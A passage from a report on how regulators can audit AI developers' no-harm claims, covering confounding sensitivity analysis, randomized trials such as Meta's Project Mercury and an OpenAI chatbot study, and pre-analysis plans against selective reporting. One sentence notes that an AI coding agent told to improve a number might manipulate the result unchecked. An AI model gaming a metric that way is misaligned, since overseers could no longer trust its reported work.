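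Some researchers use the E-value as a pass-fail test. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer, says that 1.25 is typically taken as the minimum for a causal relationship. A risk ratio of 1.04 would meet that standard. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately proposed no cut-off. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers have misused the measure, but point out that many others ignore unmeasured confounding. Of 69 comparison papers that did not report E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss it at all.

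*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) proposes an exact method for quantifying confounding. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the partial R² method to exposures assigned to whole groups, as when a company launches a feature in one country at a time. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods including the G-value, which measures how much bias it would take to change the conclusion, without requiring the analyst to describe a hidden variable. The G-value is the distance from zero effect to the nearer end of the confidence interval. For a no-harm claim, an auditor could instead measure the distance from the upper end of the interval to the harm threshold.

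### Negative controls

The methods above calculate how much a hidden common cause could change the result. A negative control can show that such a cause probably exists, even if nobody knows what it is. The auditor picks an outcome that the product cannot affect but that a hidden cause of distress might, and checks whether heavy and light users differ on that outcome.

Untreated tooth decay would work in the money-worries example. Suppose 20 percent of people with money worries have it, compared with 4 percent of others. It would then affect 8 percent of heavy users (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4) and 12 percent of light users (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4). Since a chatbot is unlikely to protect people's teeth, the auditor should conclude that heavy users are better off in some way that the developer's adjustments missed. The reported risk ratio of 1.0 for distress is then probably too low.

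In this example, the auditor could recover the true effect. The ratio for tooth decay is 8/12, or 0.67, and dividing 1.0 by 0.67 gives 1.5. But that works only because money worries happen to multiply the risk of tooth decay and of distress by the same amount. Usually an auditor can use a negative control to spot possible bias but not to correct for it.

An auditor can also use an exposure as a negative control. If heavy users of the same company's weather app were as distressed as heavy users of its chatbot, the chatbot would be a less likely cause.

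Finding no difference in the controls is weaker evidence than finding one, because a hidden cause of distress may have nothing to do with teeth or the weather. The auditor should choose the controls, since a developer could pick ones it already knew would show no difference. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) extends the robustness value to proximal methods, which use stand-ins for a hidden cause in a similar way. The extension matters because those methods also rest on assumptions that can fail.

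### Worst-case bounds for missing records

When outcomes are missing for some people, the auditor can calculate the result using the best and worst values those outcomes could have had. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents these worst-case bounds as a simpler method related to sensitivity analysis.

Suppose a developer follows up 1,000 heavy and 1,000 light users. In each group, 900 reply and 45 of them are in severe distress, so both groups show a rate of 5 percent. If none of the 100 missing people in a group are distressed, the group's true rate is 4.5 percent. If all of them are, it is 14.5 percent. Heavy use could therefore raise or lower the rate by as much as 10 percentage points.

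These bounds are wide because they are calculated without any assumption about the non-respondents. If the auditor assumes that non-respondents are between one and three times as likely to be distressed as respondents, each group's rate lies between 5 and 6 percent, and the difference is at most one point either way. Anyone can see and dispute this assumption, and the developer can replace it with data by tracing some of the non-respondents.

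NHTSA could have done the same calculation for Tesla's missing mileage. Depending on which period the 58 million unplaced miles are assigned to, the crash rate fell by up to 51 percent or rose by up to 16 percent.

Worst-case bounds are much less useful for hidden common causes. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives formulas for bounds that require no assumption about a hidden factor's strength. For the observed ratio of 1.89, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.07 and 30. To narrow this range, the auditor has to assume a limit on how strong a hidden factor could be.

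### Sensitivity analysis in fairness audits

A company that claims its model treats two groups equally is also reporting a null result, which hidden variables can undermine in the same way.

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) studied predictors designed to give a person the same prediction whatever group they belonged to, with everything else causally equal. Building such a predictor requires a causal graph, and the usual graphs assume no hidden common causes. The researchers allowed the unobserved influences on different variables to be correlated up to a chosen limit, then searched for the correlations that would make the predictor most unfair.

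Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on American law students' grades and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. In both, unfairness rose sharply with even a small amount of confounding, then stayed fairly level until the correlation was very high. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial rise in the law school data. The fair predictors still scored as less unfair than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding, but the scores are not quite comparable because the ordinary predictors were scored by how far their predictions differed from those of the fair one.

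In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined faults in the data instead. A company might measure the wrong outcome, such as biased performance reviews instead of work quality. It might know outcomes only for people it selected, as a bank knows repayment only for approved loans. Or it might influence the outcome through another decision, such as charging some borrowers higher interest. All 14 standard datasets they examined had at least one of these faults, and about 60 percent had all three.

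On one dataset, they trained a model to have equal error rates across groups, then allowed up to 5 percent of outcomes to be wrong and up to 5 percent of people to be missing. In the worst case, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. This case may be very unlikely, but it shows that the original measurement alone could not rule out severe unfairness. Measures that ignore outcomes, such as whether two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, were more robust. That does not make them better measures of fairness, because the groups may differ in ways that justify different decisions.

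Fawkes and colleagues also warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis falsely reassuring. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, so that readers can see which ones produce the result.

### A standard table for regulators

A developer that runs its own sensitivity analysis can choose the method, the benchmark and the hidden factors that favour it. Different methods can also give different answers about whether a result is robust, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right. A regulator could prevent the developer from making these choices by requiring the auditor to complete the same table in every audit. The example below uses invented figures, many of them from this section.

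| Required entry | Example for a no-harm claim |
|---|---|
| Adjusted risk ratio and 95% interval | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.1) |
| Harm threshold set by the regulator | 1.5 |
| Hidden factor that could hide a harm at the threshold | Ratios of 2.4 with use and distress |
| Hidden factor that could move the upper end of the interval to the threshold | Ratios of 2.1 with use and distress |
| Strongest disclosed variable | Isolation, with ratios of 3 and 5 |
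| Negative control chosen by the auditor | Tooth decay, risk ratio 0.67 |
| Missing outcomes | 10% in each group; difference in risk between −10 and +10 points |
| Relevant variables refused or never recorded | Money worries, never recorded |

Ding and VanderWeele recommend also showing the corrected result for a wide range of hidden factors, including some with ratios of at least 5, so that readers can judge for themselves.

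The developer in this example has not ruled out a 50 percent increase in risk. A hidden factor weaker than isolation could mask it, and the difference in tooth decay suggests that such a factor exists. Under either default, the regulator can see from the table that the developer should measure money worries next.

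## Obtaining experiments the developer did not select

Measuring money worries would account for one hidden confounder, but an auditor can rarely be sure of having listed them all. An experiment that randomises use of the product makes the list unnecessary. However, the developer usually decides which experiments to run, which to finish and which to publish.

### What randomising removes and what it leaves open

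Suppose 10,000 volunteers let a coin decide whether they may use a chatbot for the next month. In ordinary life, illness, isolation and money worries all affect who uses it. In the experiment only the coin does, so the causal graph has no other arrow into use, and the observed rates of distress are the causal ones that a no-harm claim is about:

P(distress | use) = P(distress | do(use)).

The two groups may still differ by chance. If a fifth of the volunteers have a history of mental illness, the shares in two groups of 5,000 will differ by less than 1.6 percentage points in 19 trials out of 20. The same applies to any equally common trait, even an unrecorded one, and the confidence interval allows for such differences. But the analyst has to keep everyone in the group assigned by the coin flip, because dropping people who left or didn't follow their instructions would bring back the selection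 effects that random assignment removed.

A month-long trial would miss the delayed harm in the earlier time-window example. It can also miss harm to people outside the treated group. If a heavy user stops seeing a friend and that friend is in the comparison group, both may become lonelier, and the difference between the groups will understate the damage. Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising whole schools or towns, but they then need more people, by a factor of

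1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people in each school and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between schools. With 500 pupils per school and ρ = 0.02, the trial needs about 11 times as many pupils.

Rare harms need very large trials even without that complication. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Detecting a rise to 0.18 percent would take about 287,000 people in each group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two rates. OpenAI could randomise that many people, but few outside researchers could. The rate is also an imperfect measure of harm, since people might tell a more sympathetic chatbot more about suicidal thoughts they already had.

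Finally, the result applies to the kind of people who took part. An ethics board may well insist that the trial exclude anyone with a recent crisis, and the result would then be weak evidence about the users who worry the regulator most.

### Designs an auditor could ask for

| Design | What chance decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld access | Who has to stop, or wait before starting | People may switch to a rival product |
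| Staggered release | Who gets a new feature first | The comparison ends when everyone has it |
| Random encouragement | Who receives an offer or reminder | Needs a very large sample |
| Outside tool | Whose version of the service a browser extension or similar tool alters | Reaches only volunteers, and only what the tool can change |

Withholding access comes closest to testing whether using a chatbot is harmful. If use adds three percentage points to the risk of distress, but half of the people who lose access switch to an equally harmful competitor, the measured effect will be only 1.5 points. The auditor therefore needs to ask participants who lost access what they used instead.

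Staggered release is often the easiest design to carry out, because companies tend to introduce features gradually anyway. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a memory of past conversations and releases it to another random fifth of users every two weeks. The first group will have had the feature for eight weeks when the last group receives it. The order must be random, because if paying subscribers or users in one country go first, differences between the groups will again confound the comparison.

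When nobody can dictate how much people use a product, an auditor can randomly encourage some of them to use it more. Suppose a randomly offered free month raises the share of heavy users from 20 to 30 percent, and the share of people in distress from 5.0 to 5.3 percent. The offer turned 10 percent of people into heavy users, so the average effect of heavy use on them is 0.3 / 0.10, or 3 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the offer discouraged nobody from heavy use and affected distress only through use. The second assumption might fail if saving the subscription fee eased people's money worries. The estimate also applies only to the people the offer persuaded, who may differ from those who would have been heavy users regardless.

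The main drawback is the sample size. Detecting a rise from 5.0 to 5.3 percent takes about 85,000 people per group. A trial that could assign heavy use directly would raise the rate from 5 to 8 percent, so it would need about 1,060 people per group.

Companies have already run many experiments of this kind for commercial reasons. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other companies, quotes an internal Meta slide on early tests of recommended posts in Instagram's feed. The tests showed "significant increases in consumption and time spent". Meta ran them to measure engagement, but anyone who still had the list of test groups could compare the groups on sleep, mood or account closures.

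### Project Mercury

The same brief describes an experiment that Meta designed to measure harm and then stopped. In late 2019, its researchers planned to ask a random group of people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month while others kept using them. They would work with the survey company Nielsen and combine surveys with platform logs and data from participants' phones. The outcomes included well-being, polarisation, news consumption and daily social contact. Staff considered the design better than the published research, and one document described it as one of the company's first causal approaches to Facebook's impact on people's lives.

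In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to slides from September 2020. Meta then ended the project, saying that media coverage of the company had biased participants' answers.

Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the whole effect could really come from media conditioning. Another employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it didn't publish bad results and they leaked.

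Meta disputes the plaintiffs' account of why it stopped the research. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the methodology was flawed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). In a Bluesky post reported in Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, Stone said the study had found that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

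This objection deserves an answer, because randomising does not remove expectations. People know whether they have given up Facebook, so the instruction can affect their answers in two ways:

- told to quit → less Facebook → better reported mood
- told to quit → expects to feel better → better reported mood

Prior beliefs alone cannot explain the result, because random assignment should have spread believers evenly across the groups. They matter only if believing that Facebook is harmful makes quitting feel better. Researchers could test that by asking about beliefs before the trial and checking whether participants who doubted the harm also improved. They could also measure sleep from phone data instead of mood reports, or change a feature without telling participants which version they had. An auditor should ask Meta for any data it recorded on participants' beliefs, because without such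 data Stone's explanation remains a hypothesis.

A possible expectation effect was a reason to redesign the study, and the main month-long experiment had not yet happened. But the pilot is not strong proof of harm. The brief describes it without giving the number of participants or the size of the effects, and the description comes from lawyers who have an interest in making the results look damning.

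The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the US Senate in December 2020 by answering "No" when asked whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls correlated with depression. The pilot is weaker evidence for this accusation than it first appears, because the brief's description of it does not mention teenagers. The plaintiffs' evidence about teenagers comes from other internal research, including a 2019 analysis of 13- to 17-year-olds.

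An independent experiment makes the direction of the pilot's result plausible. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' well-being improved by a small amount, about 0.09 standard deviations on average, and expectations could have contributed to this effect too.

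### The 2020 Facebook election experiments

In the same autumn as Mercury's pilot results, Meta was running much larger experiments with outside academics. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The comparison group kept the usual algorithmically ranked feed. The trial lasted from September 24 to December 23, 2020.

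Guess and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs, that the team had found "limited evidence" that the changes in what people saw had affected their political attitudes or their behaviour off the platform.

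In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, however, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to the comparison feed, Facebook's algorithmic feed, around the election. Many of these changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021.

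The original paper had put the share of untrustworthy content 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of that gap the emergency changes could explain. If the chronological feed scores 100, the algorithmic feed scores 59.1. Suppose the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent and left the chronological feed alone:

- if they applied throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have scored 59.1 / 0.76 = 78, a gap of 22 percent
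- if they applied only from November 3, or 51 of the 91 days, it would have scored about 68, a gap of 32 percent

The algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content in both cases, but by less. These figures are only approximate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate. To explain the whole gap, the changes would have had to cut the share by 41 percent throughout the trial, or by about 73 percent from November 3.

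Guess and colleagues have a partial defence. They wrote in the original paper that their results might have been different with another ranking system, and their experiment is still a valid comparison of the two feeds as they were in those three months. But it would be a mistake to treat the result as a finding about Facebook's algorithm in general, and readers who did not know about the emergency changes had little chance of avoiding that mistake.

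Bagchi and colleagues note that outsiders still do not know exactly when Meta made most of its 2020 changes or what effects they had. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its system during the study. There is no evidence that Meta made its changes for that reason, and the election was enough to explain them.

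A second limitation, unrelated to Meta's conduct, is that the experiment changed what participants saw while nearly everyone else kept the algorithmic feed. If the algorithm encourages politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, participants with a chronological feed still saw those posts, so the experiment could not measure that effect.

The project did produce a result on mental health that Meta had little reason to welcome. In its deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the experiment among the project's papers on politics. The results on emotional state appeared only in 2025, in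 a separate paper.

A small average improvement can matter in a large population. If 5 percent of people are above some threshold for severe distress, scores follow a bell curve, and everyone improves by 0.06 standard deviations, the share above the threshold falls to 4.4 percent, or about 600,000 fewer people in every 100 million.

Control over publication probably explains much of the contrast with Mercury. In the election project, the academics had the final say over the papers, so Meta could not drop a finding it disliked. Meta still had considerable influence because its employees ran the analyses on the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, judged the research rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

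### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The four-week chatbot trial with 981 participants is the closest published experiment to the running case. Fang and colleagues assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

OpenAI contributed substantially to the trial, which used ChatGPT with special instructions that produced the two voices. Four of the eleven authors worked for the company. The methods for estimating how long people used the chatbot and for detecting emotional content came from a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which also analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. It found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional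 cues, so an average over all users could easily miss what happens to this group.

The trial provides almost no evidence about heavy use, which the written claim set out earlier defines as at least two hours a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, so none met that definition. Most would have belonged in the comparison group of people who use the chatbot for less than 15 minutes a day.

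The trial randomly assigned the mode and the type of conversation, so those comparisons are its strongest part. In the main analysis, which adjusted for daily time, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. But the mode also affected daily time, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of the effect of voice, much as adjusting for sleep removed most of the chatbot's effect in an earlier example. If extra time does make people lonelier, the total effect of voice is less favourable than the adjusted estimates. An auditor should ask for the same comparison without the adjustment.

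Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot longer each day had less contact with other people, along with the greater loneliness and dependence mentioned earlier, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to the chatbot more and feel worse. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the study had no chatbot-free group for comparison, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

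The team took its baseline measurements of dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with the chatbot, so the trial would miss any dependence that developed during that week. The participants' average age was 40, so the trial doesn't show how a lonely 15-year-old would respond.

None of this means that OpenAI rigged the trial, which tested design choices such as which voice to offer. A regulator who wants to know whether heavy use causes distress needs a trial that randomises access or usage time, includes people who normally talk for hours, and lasts longer than this one.

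### Experiments without the company's permission

Researchers can also alter a platform from outside. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, participants who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about two points colder.

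X did not choose the question, the outcome or the participants, and it could not veto the paper. Because the extension receives the original feed before reordering it, researchers can also record what the platform would have shown and notice if that changes. But the method has narrower reach than a company's own experiments, because a browser extension can't alter the phone app, the experiment lasted only ten days, and the participants were people willing to install the software.

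X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues could run their experiment without an extension. In 2023, they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect. Their explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching it off.

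This finding affects how an auditor should read a null result from taking a system away from established users. Such a test measures the effect of stopping, which may be zero even if starting did lasting harm. Guess and colleagues mainly tested what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed, so their null result on attitudes does not rule out an earlier effect of joining it. Similarly, if using a chatbot has led someone to lose friends, four weeks without it may not restore those friendships. A trial that makes some new users wait for access would be better at detecting that kind of harm.

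Outsiders could study chatbots by paying people to stop using them, or by building their own interface to a developer's model and varying the instructions it receives. They could not see the developer's logs, and their samples would be too small to detect rare harms. An auditor should use independent experiments to check the direction of a company's findings, and the company's own systems to measure the size of the effects.

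### Terms to set before relying on an experiment

A developer that has run many experiments can mislead an auditor with a single honest one. Suppose a feature raises distress by one percentage point, and the company has tested it in ten separate trials, each with a standard error of one point. Any one trial has a 16 percent chance of showing no harm or even a benefit. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

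1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 82 percent.

The company could show the auditor that trial and withhold the rest. An auditor who had all ten trials could pool them, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.32 points and make the harm clear.

The experiment register described earlier therefore has to cover every test on the product, not just studies of well-being. Besides the dates, versions and outcomes, each entry should give the planned end date, the number of people assigned and how the company assigned them. The company should open the entry before the first participant joins. Each experiment also needs a permanent number, because its name may vary. Meta's staff called one project both "Project Mercury" and "the Nielsen study", so a search for either name alone could miss documents that use the other. Checking the register against invoices and contracts with survey firms can reveal missing experiments.

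When a company stops an experiment early, the auditor should receive the data, the date of the decision to stop, the reason for it and the names of the people who made it. If a company completes only the pilots that look good, its finished studies will be reassuring whatever the truth is. The auditor should also treat a stopped pilot's estimate with caution, because small studies that end on a striking result tend to exaggerate the effect. The best response is usually to repeat the study at full size with any flaw corrected.

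A company can give an auditor the full register in confidence. Companies will object that outsiders may misuse it, but that is an argument against publishing the register. A senior Meta data analyst made a similar argument to a Tennessee jury in August 2026, saying the company should not publish its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

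The last requirement is a dated record of changes to the system during the trial. For a chatbot, the record covers new model versions, changes to the hidden instructions, and adjustments to the filters that detect a crisis. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. Anyone running a four-week trial at the time would have needed to know the dates of both changes. Where possible, the developer should also keep a random group on the version from before the trial, so that the auditor can measure the effects of the changes. The auditor can check the record by sending the same test messages to accounts in each group every day.

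Meta's recent settlement shows that access to a company's data may not provide experiments the company did not select. In August 2026, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion and restrict teenagers' use of its apps. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that an independent auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents to evaluate whether Meta carries out the terms. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader, told them that someone independent must also measure the harm young people experience.

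One of the terms would have suited an experiment well. Scientific American reports that the apps will restrict minors' access by default between midnight and 6 a.m. and that a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online. If Meta introduced the restriction to whole schools or towns in random order over a few months, the foundation could find out whether it helps teenagers sleep. If everyone gets it at once, researchers will have to compare teenagers' sleep before and after, and a new school term could produce the same change.

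### Randomising a suspected harm

It would be wrong to make people talk to a chatbot for two hours a day to see whether they become suicidal. An auditor can usually randomly assign some people to use it less instead. Deactivation, usage limits and waiting lists all compare people's ordinary use with less use, so nobody faces more of the suspected harm than they would have chosen.

Reducing exposure also carries risks. Some people may depend on the chatbot for support, and losing it suddenly could hurt them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. A trial could reduce use gradually, offer human support and let people return to the chatbot at any time. It would still count them as members of their original group.

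The opposite objection is that delaying a protection leaves the comparison group in danger. This rules out a trial if good evidence already shows that the protection works. But if nobody knows whether it works, or if the developer can't introduce it everywhere at once, a random order is at least as fair as any other. People often judge such trials more harshly than untested policies. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies in which participants tended to rate a randomised comparison of two policies as less appropriate than imposing either one on everybody.

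Companies have most often fallen short on consent. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' feeds for a week without asking for their specific consent, and found very small changes in the emotional words they used. The study caused an outcry when it was published two years later. Auditors should ask for explicit consent when a trial withholds a service or measures mental health. For minor variations in a feature, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough. With children, researchers should test only reductions in use or added protections, and should get the agreement of both parent and child.

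Excluding everyone at risk would be safest for the participants but would leave the most important question unanswered. A better compromise is to include some vulnerable adults under close supervision, with a board independent of the developer that sees the results as they arrive and can stop the trial. The developer should not have that power alone, because it could end an unfavourable study and cite safety. If the board stops a trial because one group is getting worse, the auditor should receive all the data, since the group's decline is itself a finding.

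## Committing the developer to its data and analysis in advance

An auditor who has every relevant variable and experiment may still get a misleading answer, because the developer can choose how to analyse them. The developer has to define heavy use, decide whom to exclude, pick control variables and select a statistical model. Three reasonable options for each of these four choices give 81 possible analyses. The developer can run them all in an afternoon and submit the one that shows the smallest effect.

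### Searching for a favourable model

Many models can predict an outcome about equally well and still disagree about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways someone with a stake in the answer can exploit this.

Hard manipulation means editing a finished model. Many common models sum numbers stored in a set of decision trees. Someone can alter those numbers so that the changes accumulate for one loan applicant and cancel out for everyone else. On four standard datasets, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for any person they chose, with a single exception, while keeping the model's error within 1 percent of the original's.

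Soft manipulation means training many plausible models and keeping the one that gives the desired answer. Nobody tampers with the chosen model, and each step in building it is defensible. At the same 1 percent tolerance, searching through such models could reverse the decision for 4.6 to 48.5 percent of people, depending on the dataset.

Both methods also work on estimates of cause and effect. Chou and colleagues estimated how much climate change has contributed to extreme wildfire growth in California, meaning more than 10,000 acres in a day. Their data cover 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020, of which 380, or 2.1 percent, were extreme. A model learns from these days how weather and terrain affect a fire's growth. It then predicts how often extreme growth would have occurred on the same days in a pre-industrial climate. The share of the risk due to climate change is

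1 − (predicted pre-industrial rate / observed rate).

The most accurate model from an ordinary search gave a share of 0.32, which implies a pre-industrial rate of about 1.4 percent. Chou and colleagues then searched 3,200 candidates for models almost as accurate and found estimates from 0.48 down to −0.11. The lowest implies that climate change made extreme growth less likely. They could get anything from 1.0 to −15.3 by editing a model. The latter figure is absurd and implies that extreme growth was 16 times as common in the pre-industrial climate.

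The estimates can vary this much because an analyst can test a model's accuracy only on days that happened. Two models with the same predictions for those days may have different predictions for the same days in another climate. A chatbot developer would have similar freedom if it trained a model on its users and then predicted how distressed its heavy users would have been as light users.

Checking several measures of performance helps. When Chou and colleagues also required, among other things, that the predicted and observed rates match, the search could no longer reverse the wildfire estimate, and neither could editing. But searching could still lower it to 0.01 and editing to 0.04.

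The paper does not show that companies do this, and its tests covered models of tabular data, not language models. It also points out that this could happen unintentionally if a developer tells an AI coding agent to improve a number and does not check how the agent did so.

### What each level of access would catch

Chou and colleagues work out which manipulations an auditor could identify with increasing amounts of information.

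| The auditor receives | Editing a model | Choosing among plausible models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes, because the developer can describe the edit vaguely | Passes, because the developer can justify a search in broad terms |
| Also the ability to query the model | Passes, because queries do not reveal edited numbers | Passes, because the chosen model answers consistently |
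| Also training data and code | Identified, because the code reveals the original model | Passes, because the code reproduces the chosen model exactly |
| Also a plan filed in advance | Identified | Identified if the model did not come from the planned search |

They assume that developers avoid outright fabrication for fear of penalties but may call an edit "post-processing". The third row matters most for an auditor who has full access. Rerunning the developer's code would confirm that the submitted model is genuine, but would not reveal the 3,199 models the developer discarded. Records of the company's computing jobs might reveal those models, if the company kept the records.

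The result in the last row depends on how specific the plan is. If a developer registers "a search over standard models", almost any choice will comply. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting that required such a plan.

### Why a plan helps when interests differ

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) shows that a pre-analysis plan becomes useful when the analyst and the decision-maker want different things, as a drug company and its regulator do. Rational researchers working only for themselves would not need one, since they would gain nothing by misleading themselves. In the paper's model, the analyst can withhold a result but cannot lie about it, and the decision-maker cannot tell whether an unreported result exists.

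Suppose a developer tests a safeguard at two sites, and the regulator accepts that it works if the estimated benefit exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A useless safeguard would pass this test by chance 5 percent of the time. But if the developer can see the results before choosing whether to report site A, site B or the two combined, and the regulator takes the report at face value, that chance rises to about 11 percent.

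The regulator could demand both results and reject the claim if either is missing. But suppose, as in Kasy and Spiess's example, that site A has a 90 percent chance of producing a result and site B has a 50 percent chance. If the true benefit is two standard errors at each site, a test that needs both results would detect it 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a test that uses only site A.

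The developer may know better than the regulator which sites will produce results. If site A is about to close, the best test uses site B. The regulator can safely let the developer choose the site, as long as the developer chooses before seeing any results. If the developer could see both results before choosing, a useless safeguard would pass almost 10 percent of the time.

Kasy and Spiess prove that the regulator's best procedure is to let the developer commit to any test with an acceptable error rate. The regulator then carries out the test, assuming the worst about any missing results. This supports the rule proposed earlier for variables that a developer refuses to supply.

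The argument assumes that the developer wants the test to find something. This holds when the developer claims that a safeguard works. It also holds when the developer claims that its system does no harm and the regulator refuses approval by default, because the developer then bears the burden of proof. If the regulator approves by default, the developer benefits when a test finds nothing, so it could commit to a valid test whose sample is too small to detect harm. The regulator would then also have to set a minimum sample size.

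### Private tests after the registered one

A developer can follow its plan and then run further tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that publicly commits to one experiment, may run others afterwards, and reveals only the results it likes. The receiver does not know how many more experiments the sender can run.

A numerical example shows why this can hurt the developer. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a product is harmless. It gives limited approval if its confidence reaches one third and full approval if it reaches two thirds. The registered test always clears a harmless product and clears a harmful one half the time. After a pass, the regulator's confidence is

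0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

just enough for limited approval.

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the developer can also run a conclusive test in private. It would reveal a good result to get full approval and hide a bad one. If the regulator sees a pass and then hears nothing, its confidence falls to

(1/3 × 0.5) / (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3) = 0.2,

and it refuses approval. An honest developer that never ran a second test is refused too.

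Dai and colleagues prove that the developer would do better if it could rule out private tests whenever the regulator is uncertain enough about how many such tests are possible and the developer could gain by selectively revealing more results after the registered test. A developer in that position has its own reason to accept a complete register of experiments. If the regulator knows how many further tests the developer can run, the developer can prove it is hiding nothing by disclosing that many results, even uninformative ones.

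A legal duty to report is not enough without enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit results in the United States in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent did so within the one-year limit.

### What to fix in advance

A pre-analysis plan can specify the variables, data cleaning and statistical models. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, notes that researchers who must also report every planned result have much less room to search the data for a favourable one. For an AI audit, the plan also needs to cover the search for a model, the end date and the system being audited.

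| Choice | Example of a commitment | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Hours of use from server logs, the questionnaire score, and control variables that all predate first use | Adding a control such as later sleep because it shrinks the effect |
| Exclusions | Remove only duplicate and test accounts | Dropping people who left |
| Model search | Every model type, setting and random seed, and the rule for choosing the winner | Searching until the estimate suits |
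| Stopping rule | One analysis, twelve months after the last person joins | Stopping when the results look good |
| System version | The model version, hidden instructions and crisis filters | Testing a safer version than users get |

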